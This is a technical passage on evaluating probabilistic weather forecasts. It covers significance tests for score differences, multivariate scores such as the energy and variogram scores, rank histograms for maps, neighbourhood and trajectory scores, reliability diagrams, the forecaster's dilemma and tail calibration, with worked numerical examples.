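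The CRPS formula shows why such small differences in score can hide differences in spread. If errors are normal and the spread is 15% too small, the expected CRPS is only 0.6% higher than with the correct spread. Even a slight loss of accuracy would outweigh the benefit of correcting the spread, which is probably what happened with the random vector. But the fine-tuning was short, and the vector added parameters that the first stage had not trained, so longer training might have closed the gap.

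Lakatos found a similar conflict in temperature forecasts for German stations left out of training. With the full set of predictors, two neural networks had the best CRPS, but their 96% intervals covered only about 92% and 93% of outcomes. A statistical method that groups similar stations covered 96.3%, but its intervals were 36% wider than those of the better-scoring network, and its point errors were larger. The network could still be the better starting point if a forecaster can widen its intervals, but a place with no measurements has no local errors for estimating the right width.

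### Testing whether a score difference is chance

In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for a difference between two forecasters' scores. For forecasts over many places, the tester first averages each forecaster's score over all stations on each day, as Lakatos does. Let d_t be the new model's average minus the old model's on day t, and let d̄ be the mean of these differences over T days. Each day then counts as one observation, so correlation between stations no longer distorts the standard error.

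Differences on nearby days can still be correlated. If γ_k is the covariance between differences k days apart, a common estimate of the variance is

V = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) γ_k,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L, the longest lag included. The weights shrink as the lag grows, which prevents V from becoming negative. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/T).

If the two forecasters are equally good, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in a long record, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

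Suppose a new model lowers the average CRPS by 0.020 m/s at 50 stations over 365 days. The score differences have a standard deviation of 0.42 m/s across individual station-days and 0.15 m/s across daily averages. The daily averages have autocorrelations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 at lags of one, two and three days.

| Treatment of the data | Standard error (m/s) | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 18,250 independent station-days | 0.0031 | −6.4 |
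| 365 independent daily averages | 0.0079 | −2.5 |
| Daily averages, correlation up to three days | 0.0107 | −1.9 |

The evidence is not quite significant after allowing for both kinds of correlation, although it looked overwhelming before. Correlation reduces the effective sample size here, as it does in coverage tests.

The tester also has to choose L. For daily forecasts made k days ahead, errors can be correlated for up to k − 1 days even if the forecasts are ideal, so L should be at least that large. Spells of similar weather can make the correlation last longer, so it is sensible to check whether a larger L changes the conclusion.

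Gneiting and colleagues use a different, block-based method for their potential CRPS. Their forecasts start twice a day, so at a lead time of k days they divide the series of score differences into blocks of 2k forecasts. They then randomly keep or flip the sign of each block, repeat this 1,000 times, and rank the actual difference among the results. If the two models were equally good, either sign would be equally likely for each block. Keeping the blocks intact preserves the short-term correlation.

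A highly significant difference in scores does not show that the better model is calibrated. With enough data, the test would confirm that the new model in the first example beats the old one, despite the new model's 73% coverage. The test is therefore worth running on the recalibrated scores as well as on the original ones. It also leaves out some sources of uncertainty. A neural network's score can depend on its random starting weights, so Lakatos trained each network ten times and averaged the scores. The reference data can matter too. When Gneiting and colleagues compared the physical model HRES with neural models that started from a different analysis of the weather, the ranking for near-ground temperature depended on which analysis they treated as the truth.

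## Checking whole maps and sequences

Testing each place and date separately can't show whether a forecaster has correctly judged how errors at different places and times are related. Many users depend on that judgment. For example, a grid operator needs to know a region's total wind power, a flood manager the highest water level along a river, and a hospital the number of hot days in a row. Joint calibration applies the earlier definition to whole maps or sequences, requiring that nobody can tell the observed one from a random draw from the forecast.

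### Right in every cell, wrong for the region

Suppose a region has 100 cells, and the forecast errors in each cell are normal with mean zero and variance 1. The forecaster states exactly this distribution for every cell, so coverage is correct everywhere. However, the errors in any two cells have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the total error is the sum of 100 variances and 9,900 covariances:

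100 + 9,900 × 0.3 = 3,070,

which gives a standard deviation of 55.4. A forecaster who treats the cells as independent leaves out the covariances and states a standard deviation of 10. The 90% interval for the total then extends only 16.4 to either side, and it covers 2Φ(16.4/55.4) − 1, or 23%, of outcomes.

| How the forecaster gets the interval for the total | Half-width of 90% interval | Coverage |
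|---|---|---|
| Correct correlation | 91 | 90% |
| Cells treated as independent | 16 | 23% |
| Adding up the limits of the cells' intervals | 164 | 99.7% |

Assuming independence can make a forecaster overstate or understate a risk. In this example, the true chance that at least one cell exceeds its forecast by 3 or more is 8.6%, but the independent forecast gives 12.6%. The true chance that at least half the cells exceed their forecasts by 1 or more is about 4%, but the independent forecast gives practically zero. Assuming independence between days can also understate the chance that an event lasts several days. If the temperature has a 10% chance of being above a threshold on any day, but a 60% chance after a day above it, the chance that three given days in a row are all above it is 3.6%. Multiplying the daily probabilities gives 0.1%.

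Testers should check the totals, maxima and durations that users act on. They calculate each quantity for every ensemble member and for the observed map, then apply the usual coverage tests, rank histograms and CRPS. This requires complete ensemble members, because a list of quantiles for each cell contains no information about dependence between cells. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) builds multivariate scores in the same way, by applying proper scores to summaries of the map.

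A forecast can still get the total right with the wrong correlations, because the variance of the total depends only on the average correlation. Suppose another forecaster treats the two halves of the region as independent, with a correlation of 0.606 within each half. The average correlation over all pairs is still 0.3, so the forecast for the total is right. But the forecast gives the difference between the halves a standard deviation of 55.4, when the correct value is 8.4. An operator who moves power between the halves would notice the error at once.

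### The energy and variogram scores

Testers who don't know which quantities users need can score the whole map. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed, replaces the distances in the CRPS with distances between maps:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

Here y is the observed map, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all sites. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

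Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced the variogram score in 2015 to test dependence more directly. It compares the observed difference between each pair of sites with the difference that the forecaster expected:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

The tester chooses the weights wᵢⱼ, for example to emphasise neighbouring stations. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) gives 0.5 and 1 as typical choices of p.

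Suppose the wind is 9 m/s at each of two sites, and three forecasters each issue two equally likely members. The variogram scores below use p = 0.5 and count the pair of sites once.

| Members (site 1, site 2) | CRPS at each site | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) and (10, 10) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (6, 10) and (10, 6) | 1.00 | 1.75 | 4 |
| (11, 11) and (15, 15) | 3.00 | 4.24 | 0 |

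In the second row, both members are √10 = 3.16 from the outcome. They are 5.66 apart, so two random draws differ by 2.83 on average, and subtracting half of that gives an energy score of 3.16 − 1.41 = 1.75. Each member differs by 4 m/s between the sites, while the observed difference is zero, so the variogram score is (0 − √4)² = 4.

The first two forecasts have identical distributions at each site, so the CRPS can't distinguish them, but both multivariate scores can. The third forecast is 5 m/s higher than the first at both sites, yet its variogram score is still perfect. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) notes that adding the same amount to the forecast at every site doesn't change this score, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

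The variogram score also fails to detect errors in the uncertainty that all sites share. In the 100-cell region, the difference between two cells has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4. A forecaster who treats the cells as independent and gives each a variance of 0.7 gets the variance of every difference right, and so gets the best possible expected variogram score. Yet the forecaster's 90% intervals cover only 83% of outcomes in each cell and 20% of outcomes for the total. A tester who uses the variogram score therefore also needs to check the individual sites and the total.

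### The dispute over the energy score

The energy score, by contrast, is not very sensitive to errors in the dependence between cells. If the forecaster gives each of the 100 cells the correct variance of 1 but treats them as independent, the expected energy score is only 0.7% higher than that of the correct forecast, even though the interval for the total covers only 23% of outcomes. The expected variogram score is 4.8% higher.

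Pierre Pinson and Julija Tastu drew attention to this problem in 2013. They found that, for two normally distributed variables, the energy score was sensitive to errors in the mean, less sensitive to errors in the variance and least sensitive to errors in the correlation. In their worst case, where the variables were perfectly correlated but the forecast treated them as uncorrelated, the score changed by only 7%. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) reports the same pattern with a modern forecasting model. A component that changed only the dependence between values improved a normalised joint logarithmic score by 0.17 to 0.38 but barely changed the energy score. Refitting only the distributions of the individual values changed the energy score several times as much.

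Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, dispute the conclusion many people drew from such results, arguing that the size of a change in score reveals little about whether a tester can detect it. Even a perfect forecast has a large energy score when the weather is hard to predict, so any improvement looks small as a percentage. To be detectable, the change must be large compared with how much score differences vary from case to case, which the Diebold–Mariano test measures. Using this test, they found that the energy score detected forecast errors, including errors in dependence, about as well as other scores did.

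Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, ran a larger comparison on financial data. They used three data sets, covering exchange rates, US interest rates and commodity indices, with eight daily series in each. They fitted eight forecasting models to past data and treated each model in turn as the truth, drawing 5,000 outcomes for the next day from it and scoring all eight forecasts on them. Repeating this every quarter gave 198 dates across the three data sets, or almost 1,600 experiments for each score.

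They measured the error rate, which is how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. They also divided each model's average score by the true model's and averaged these ratios. The error rates below are for a true model whose volatilities and correlations both change over time, and the ratios cover all eight choices of true model.

| Score | Error rate on single outcomes | Average score relative to the true model |
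|---|---|---|
| Energy | 39–42% | 1.23 |
| Variogram, p = 0.5 | 31–32% | 2.79 |
| Variogram, p = 1 | 39–42% | 5.30 |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 50–54% | 78.13 |

The variogram score with p = 2 had by far the highest ratio, but it chose the true model only about half the time. Squaring the differences between series lets a few extreme outcomes dominate the average, so the score sometimes ranked a wrong model first even with 5,000 outcomes. This supports Ziel and Berk's point that a large change in score isn't necessarily a reliable one. It also weakens the case against the energy score, which had the lowest ratio but an error rate similar to the variogram score with p = 1.

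Alexander and colleagues concluded that p = 0.5 performed best in most settings. But their models differ in the distributions of the individual series as well as in the dependence between them, so the study shows which score best identifies the right model without isolating how well each detects wrong correlations. The results might also differ for weather maps with thousands of cells. A sensible choice is to report the energy score as an overall measure, along with the variogram score with p = 0.5.

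Ziel and Berk propose completely separating errors in the dependence between sites from errors at individual sites. Their method converts the values at each site into PIT values and applies the energy score to the resulting vectors, which contain only the dependence. It then multiplies the result by an ordinary score for the individual sites, such as the CRPS. In their simulations, the dependence score distinguished correct from incorrect dependence very strongly. But the conversion needs the true distribution at each site, which is unknown. If the tester uses a forecast distribution that is too wide, the PIT values cluster around 0.5 and a wrong forecast can score better than the right one. Ziel and Berk reduce this problem by replacing each site's PIT values with their ranks over the whole test period.

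### Rank histograms for maps

Rank histograms can also show what is wrong with forecasts of whole maps. The tester reduces each map to one number, called a pre-rank, and then ranks the observed map's number among those of the ensemble members. As at a single site, calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram.

Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, proposed two pre-ranks. Both start from the rank r of a map's value at each site among all m maps, which are the members plus the outcome. The average rank is the mean of r over the sites. Band depth, apart from a constant, is the mean of (m − r)(r − 1), which is largest for maps near the middle of the ensemble. With four members and four sites, the observed map might have the following pre-ranks:

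| Rank of the outcome at each site | Average rank | Band depth |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 5, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the second row, the outcome is outside the ensemble at every site, but the average rank does not show this because the high and low ranks cancel. Band depth shows that the map is unusual but not whether it is too high or too low.

The average rank also depends on how the sites are correlated. If the forecaster treats sites as independent when they actually rise and fall together, a member ranks high at some sites and low at others, so its average is close to the middle. The outcome's average is more often extreme, so the histogram is U-shaped. In the extreme case of 19 members whose values are independent across 12 sites and an outcome that is identical at all 12, the average rank has a standard deviation of about 1.7 for a member and 5.5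 for the outcome. Forecasts with too much correlation produce a hump-shaped histogram instead.

A U shape can also mean that the forecasts are too narrow at each site, so it is best to check the single-site histograms first. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues did so with ECMWF temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport, at 12 lead times from 6 to 72 hours, over 823 days. They corrected the ensemble separately at each lead time until it was nearly calibrated at all of them. They then compared three ways of combining the corrected values into sequences:

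- When they combined the lead times independently, the average-rank histogram was U-shaped, and the observed sequences were too often among the outermost by band depth.
- Ensemble copula coupling puts the corrected values in the same order as the raw members, so the warmest raw member at noon also gets the warmest corrected value at noon. This greatly improved the histograms, but the observed sequences were still somewhat too extreme.
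- Drawing errors for all lead times together, with the correlations of recent errors, made the histograms almost flat.

No pre-rank detects every fault. In one simulation, the outcome's correlations were alternately higher and lower than the forecast's as the time between two points increased. These differences cancelled out in the average rank, so its histogram was flat, but band depth still showed a problem. An older pre-rank counts how many maps are no higher than a given one at every site. With many sites, almost no map is lower than another everywhere, so most maps tie. The tester breaks the ties at random, so the histogram is flat even for very bad forecasts.

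*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) recommends several simple pre-ranks that each measure one understandable feature of a map, such as its mean, its variance, the similarity of neighbouring cells, the fraction of cells above a threshold, or whether variation is the same in all directions. Ranking the mean is equivalent to ranking the regional total, so the practical rule about users' quantities is a special case of this method.

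They applied these pre-ranks to five-day wind forecasts on a grid of 1,056 cells in central Europe, with 11 ensemble members and 1,045 test dates. The raw ensemble was slightly too narrow in individual cells, and a statistical correction in each cell fixed this. The maps reliably predicted the wind's variance across the region but severely underestimated how similar neighbouring cells were. Ensemble copula coupling didn't help, because it copies its ordering from the raw ensemble. The Schaake shuffle, which takes its ordering from past observed maps, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

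Allen and colleagues tested these histograms formally with e-values, which let a tester check the evidence after every forecast without raising the false-alarm rate. With 11 members, each of the 12 ranks has probability 1/12 if the forecasts are calibrated. If earlier results suggest that today's rank has probability 1/6, today's e-value is the ratio of the two probabilities, (1/6) / (1/12) = 2. For one-day forecasts, the tester multiplies the daily e-values and rejects calibration at the 5% level once the product reaches 20. Allen and colleagues needed a higher threshold, about 260, because the forecasts were for five days ahead and they ran three tests at once. All three versions of the wind forecasts exceeded this threshold for the similarity of neighbouring cells, so calibration was rejected for each.

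### Displaced storms

Cell-by-cell scores also handle small, intense features poorly. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on cell 5 in a row of ten cells, and a forecast puts the same storm in cell 6. The squared error is 100 in cell 5, where the forecast missed the rain, and 100 in cell 6, where it gave a false alarm, for a total of 200. A forecast of no rain has a total of only 100, and a forecast of 5 mm in each of the two cells has a total of 50. This double penalty gives the most useful warning the worst score and encourages blurred forecasts.

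An ensemble can avoid much of the penalty by expressing uncertainty about the storm's position, but cell-by-cell scores can't show whether its members are realistic. Suppose a storm is certain to hit exactly one of five cells, each with a 20% chance. Every member should then contain exactly one storm. An ensemble that treats the cells as independent can give each one the same 20% chance and get the same expected scores, but it gives a 33% chance of no storm and a 26% chance of two or more.

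Neighbourhood scores tolerate small displacements by comparing areas instead of single cells. The best known is the fractions skill score, which Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean published in 2008. The tester chooses a rainfall threshold and a window size, then finds the fraction of cells above the threshold in each window, f in the forecast and o in the observations. The score is

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²),

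where 1 is perfect. For the displaced storm, it is 0 with windows of one cell, 0.67 with three cells and 0.80 with five. The forecast of no rain scores 0 at every size, so the displaced storm now ranks above it. Repeating the calculation for several window sizes shows at what scale the forecast becomes useful.

For an ensemble, f can be the average fraction over the members. The result then measures skill rather than calibration, because averaging discards the stated uncertainty. To test calibration, the tester can use the fraction of cells above the threshold as a pre-rank and rank the observed fraction among the members' fractions. Windows also hide errors smaller than the window, so their size should suit the decision. A 20 km displacement may not matter to a regional power company, but it matters to a town below a dam.

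Spatial spectra show whether forecast maps have realistic detail. They measure how much of a map's variation occurs at each wavelength, and blurred forecasts have too little at short wavelengths. The comparison should use individual ensemble members, because the ensemble mean ought to be smoother than a real weather map. A spectrum doesn't depend on where features are, so moving the storm from cell 5 to cell 6 leaves it unchanged, and a map from a random past day could have an excellent spectrum but no value as a forecast. A good spectrum is therefore no evidence that the stated uncertainty is right.

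### Scoring whole trajectories

In *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, Dodson and Dutta (2025) propose a score for how a map changes over time. They treat the values at all cells as the coordinates of a point, which traces a path as the weather changes. The signature of a path is an infinite list of integrals that describe its shape. The first terms are the net changes in each coordinate, and later terms measure how the coordinates move relative to one another.

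For example, suppose a front raises the wind index from 0 to 1 at sites A and B. The net change at each site is 1, whichever site the front reaches first. But the second-order term ∫A dB is 1 if A rises before B and 0 if B rises before A. The signature can therefore detect when a forecast moves the front in the wrong direction, even if the forecast's start and end values are right.

Nobody can calculate an infinite list, but there is a way to obtain the inner product of two signatures, K, by solving a differential equation. K measures how similar two paths are, and the score is

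E K(X, X′) − 2E K(X, y).

This score resembles the energy score but uses similarity in place of distance. A signature alone does not depend on how fast the values change or on any constant bias, so Dodson and Dutta add time as an extra coordinate to capture the speed and start every path at zero to capture the bias. They prove that the score is then strictly proper under certain conditions, such as values that stay within fixed limits.

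They first used it to compare existing weather models' forecasts for 2020, up to 15 days ahead. The new score mostly agreed with standard scores, but not always. For example, the neural model FuXi did better on near-ground wind over long paths than its squared errors at long lead times suggested. The new score could reflect realistic development that other scores miss, but the comparison can't confirm this because nobody knows the true ranking.

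Dodson and Dutta compared the new signature score with the energy score, the variogram score and squared error on a simulation of spreading fire, where the truth was known. They varied one parameter at a time. All four scores reacted similarly to errors in vegetation growth. When the forecast fire spread too fast, the signature score rose much more steeply than the others. When it spread too slowly, the signature score levelled off because the fires died out and their paths looked alike. As in the dispute over the energy score, a steep rise doesn't by itself show that a score is more reliable on a limited number of cases.

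They also trained a small neural network on the score to predict the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface on a coarse global grid. The calibration error below is the median gap between coverage and nominal level across 100 levels. R² is the share of variance the forecast explains.

| Steps in the path | Calibration error | R² | CRPS divided by the standard deviation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
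| 2 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.59 |

Dodson and Dutta conclude that the network outperforms climatology for paths of up to fifteen steps, partly because the last column stays well below 1. A benchmark of 1 is too lenient, because if outcomes are roughly normal, always forecasting their long-run distribution scores 1/√π, or about 0.56. Judged against 0.56, and by R², the network has no advantage over climatology at fifteen steps. Its coverage was also typically off by 9 to 21 percentage points, even though it was trained on a strictly proper score for whole paths. The network was small and had only six years of training data, so a larger one might do better.

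Dodson and Dutta calculate the score separately for each band of latitude, because grid cells near the poles are smaller, and then take a weighted average. This means the score can't detect when a forecast gets the dependence between latitudes wrong. They leave out rainfall because its many zeros would need a different method of calculation. The calculation sometimes broke down numerically during training, so they stabilised it with a scaling factor that has no theoretical basis.

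## Threshold events and extremes

Many decisions depend on whether a value crosses a threshold. For example, a crane operator stops work above a certain wind speed. Every forecast distribution implies a probability for such an event, and testers can check these probabilities directly. However, even a long record contains few extreme outcomes, and scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred favours forecasters who exaggerate the risk.

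### From a distribution to an exceedance probability

The probability of exceeding a threshold t is 1 − F(t). Rainfall forecasts often state the probability of no rain, p₀, separately. The probability of exceeding t is then (1 − p₀) times the probability that the total exceeds t when it rains. If p₀ is 60% and 5% of wet totals exceed 10 mm, the probability of more than 10 mm is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%.

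The share of ensemble members above the threshold is a poor estimate of a rare event's probability. If an event has a 1% chance, a perfect 50-member ensemble has no members above the threshold in 61% of cases, and the forecast probability is then zero. Fitting a smooth curve to the members avoids the zeros, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

The chance that a total over several hours exceeds a threshold also depends on how the hours are related. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) compares two ways of combining hourly rainfall forecasts for the United States into six-hour totals. The baseline added up independent draws from the six hourly distributions. At a lead time of 12 hours, when it gave about a 90% chance of exceeding 0.25 mm, the event happened only about 77% of the time. With a small neural network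 that learned how the hours were related, events forecast at 90% happened about 90% of the time. As with the grid cells in the previous section, treating correlated hours as independent overstates the chance that at least one of them is wet.

### Building a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often an event occurred against its forecast probability, so calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal. The tester groups cases with similar probabilities and calculates the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each group. A year of forecasts at 50 stations for winds above 10 m/s might give the following:

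| Forecast probability | Cases | Mean forecast | Events | Observed frequency | 95% range if calibrated, independent cases | 95% range if calibrated, correlated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 14,000 | 1% | 182 | 1.3% | 0.8–1.2% | 0.5–1.5% |
| 5–20% | 2,500 | 11% | 300 | 12.0% | 9.8–12.2% | 7.3–14.7% |
| 20–40% | 1,000 | 29% | 270 | 27.0% | 26.2–31.8% | 20.6–37.4% |
| 40–60% | 500 | 49% | 210 | 42.0% | 44.6–53.4% | 35.9–62.1% |
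| 60–100% | 250 | 74% | 130 | 52.0% | 68.6–79.4% | 57.7–90.3% |

The forecasts implied 1,135 events and 1,092 occurred, so the average probability was about right. But the highest probabilities were much too high. If the cases were independent, three groups would be outside their ranges. The last column triples the standard errors to allow for correlation, and only the bottom group is still outside its range. That group has just 1.4% of the cases, but users are most likely to act in these cases.

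Each point belongs at the mean forecast of its group, not at the middle of the bin. In the top row, the mean is 1% and the middle is 2.5%. Plotting the observed frequency of 1.3% at 2.5% would make the forecasts look too high, when they were slightly too low.

To estimate the correlated ranges, the tester can resample whole days, which keeps stations from the same day together. Each resample gives a new diagram, and the variation between diagrams gives the standard errors. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) resamples its scores this way, drawing 92 days with replacement from its 92 test days, 500 times. If the weather persists for several days, the resampled blocks need to be longer than one day. Mariya used 30-day blocks and checked the results with blocks of 10 and 60 days.

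Changing the number of bins can drastically alter a reliability diagram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this by plotting the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The paper replaces these bins with isotonic regression, the averaging method described earlier, which produces flat stretches that act as bins determined by the data. For ECMWF's forecasts at Niamey, this gave an event frequency of 12.5% for all stated probabilities from 17% to 38%, and 48% for those from 40% to 81%.

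Dimitriadis and colleagues add either a consistency band around the diagonal, which shows how far calibrated forecasts would stray from it by chance, or a confidence band around the fitted curve, which shows the uncertainty about the true frequencies. Both are calculated as if cases were independent, or at least exchangeable, so they are usually too narrow for a network of stations.

### Why overall coverage says little about the tail

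With 1,000 independent cases, about ten outcomes should exceed a correct 99% quantile, and the count will be from 4 to 16 in about 96% of such records. If the true exceedance rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the count would still be in that range two thirds of the time. Correlation between cases makes such errors even harder to detect. If the 1,000 cases carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, the expected count is equivalent to two exceedances, and chance could easily explain an observed rate twice the stated one.

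Far more data are available for testing coverage of the central 90% interval than for testing forecasts of extremes, but coverage doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution outside the interval. Suppose that outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. A forecaster issues a normal distribution whose central 90% interval contains exactly 90% of outcomes. Values that the forecaster gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded are exceeded more than six times in 1,000 cases.

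### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the days when an extreme occurred doesn't work, even though extremes do the most harm. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show why in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part μ with variance 1/3 and a random part with variance 2/3. Outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, counted as extremes. The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. The "extremist" issued the same distribution shifted upwards by 2.5.

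| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, extremes only | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extremes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores far worse overall but better on extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecaster's μ averages only 0.67, because most of a large outcome usually comes from the random part. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is closer to 2. If the random part is small, the ideal forecaster scores better even on extreme outcomes, so the problem is worst where events are hard to predict.

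A proper score becomes improper when the tester selects cases by their observed outcome. Station A's forecast gives a 16% chance of wind above 10 m/s. If the forecaster knows that the tester will score only the days with such winds, the forecaster can get the best score by stating a 100% chance every day.

The same reversal occurs with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. For growth one quarter ahead, a model with changing volatility scored better than a simpler one, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330. But the simpler model scored slightly better on the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth. When they scored inflation forecasts only on quarters with high inflation, all four models appeared to predict the current quarter less well than a quarter much further ahead.

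Benchmarks built from case studies face this problem. *Extreme Weather Bench*, by McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), collects heat waves, freezes, severe storms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers from 2020 to 2024. It adds marginal events for the first three categories, which reduces the advantage of always predicting disaster, but only scoring every case removes the incentive to exaggerate.

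### Threshold-weighted scores

The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every case and instead restricts the range of values over which it compares the forecast with the outcome:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The threshold-weighted CRPS usually uses a weight w(x) that is 1 for x at or above a threshold t and 0 below it. The score is then the integral of the Brier scores for all thresholds from t upwards, so it is proper. For an ensemble, the tester replaces every member and outcome below t with t, then calculates the ordinary CRPS.

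Suppose that t is 10 m/s and an honest forecaster's members are 8, 9, 12 and 14 m/s, while an alarmist's are all 14 m/s. With the standard estimator, the scores are:

| Outcome (m/s) | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.125 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.625 | 4.000 |

The alarmist scores better on the windy day but is penalised heavily for the false alarm. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the alarmist would have the better average score only if the windy one occurred more than 96% of the time. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecaster had a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses this score to compare a neural weather ensemble with ECMWF's for the same reason. For point forecasts, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops error measures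 that emphasise extremes without encouraging exaggeration.

Weighting often reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between forecasters. Most cases contribute almost nothing to the weighted score, so the comparison depends mostly on a few exceedances. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test compares their unweighted logarithmic scores.

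A very high threshold can give the worse forecast a better weighted CRPS. When no outcome in the record exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast puts above it, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. Lerch and colleagues showed this using samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. They compared a normal forecast with a better one, an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. As the threshold rose, tests on the weighted score came to favour the mixture almost never and the normal forecast increasingly often. Testers should therefore report the unweighted score and the number of exceedances alongside the weighted score.

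### Tail calibration

Weighted scores rank forecasters but don't show whether the tail probabilities are right. As noted earlier, no single proper score can verify the tails, and Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that combining several scores doesn't help. They propose checking two properties above a high threshold t:

- **Occurrence:** the number of outcomes above t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, should be close to 1.
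- **Severity:** among outcomes above t, the values of (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) should be uniform between 0 and 1. This "excess PIT" is the PIT value of the outcome within the part of the forecast above t.

If station A's wind reaches 12 m/s and t is 10 m/s, the excess PIT is (0.977 − 0.841) / 0.159, or 0.86. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast's tail is too light. The severity check uses only cases with extreme outcomes, but it doesn't reward exaggeration in the same way, because it compares each outcome with the forecast's own distribution above t. The occurrence check is still necessary, because a forecaster who doubles every exceedance probability but keeps the shape of the tail would pass on severity alone.

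Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold t approaches the highest possible outcome. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed threshold, which is the only version that can be tested with real data. Under either definition, ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. The unfocused forecaster from the earlier simulation has a perfectly flat PIT histogram, but its occurrence ratio at a threshold of 3 is only 0.59. An occurrence ratio near 1 does not guarantee tail calibration either. The ratio in the reliability table is 0.96, even though the highest forecast probabilities are far too high.

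Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts at 112 European stations. They corrected ECMWF's ensemble in two ways, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which allows heavier tails. Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better. But its tail was much too light at 10 and 15 mm, while the GEV version was close to tail-calibrated, so choosing by CRPS would have selected the forecast with the worse tail. The formal tests treated all cases as independent, so the GEV version's few low p-values could partly reflect correlation between stations. The logistic version's p-values were effectively zero, which is harder to explain by correlation.

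Wessel and colleagues found the same problem in three-day wind forecasts at 124 UK stations. A simple statistical model trained on the CRPS was well calibrated overall but too light-tailed above 12.5 m/s, roughly the top 2.5% of winds. More flexible neural models failed too. They then changed the simple model's training objective:

| Term added to the CRPS in training | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
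|---|---|---|---|
| Tail miscalibration | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |

The second option gives most of the improvement in the tail with far smaller drawbacks, at least for this model and these weights.

*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) proposes a way to rank models of heavy-tailed data by how well they describe the tail. The method divides the largest outcomes by a high threshold taken from the data and scores the ratios against the tail that each model implies. For example, one model might imply that 25% of exceedances are more than twice the threshold, and another only 6%. The theory assumes independent outcomes from one fixed distribution, so it suits insurance claims better than daily weather maps.

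### Thunderstorm forecasts at two thresholds

In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) give an example in which calibration depends on both threshold and lead time. Their neural model, StormScope, predicts radar echoes over the United States every ten minutes from satellite, radar and lightning data. They compared its 16-member ensembles with those of the US government's Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), a physical model, in 929 forecasts from March to August 2025. The thresholds were echo strengths of 40 dBZ, typical of moderate to heavy rain, and 55 dBZ, which indicates very heavy rain or hail.

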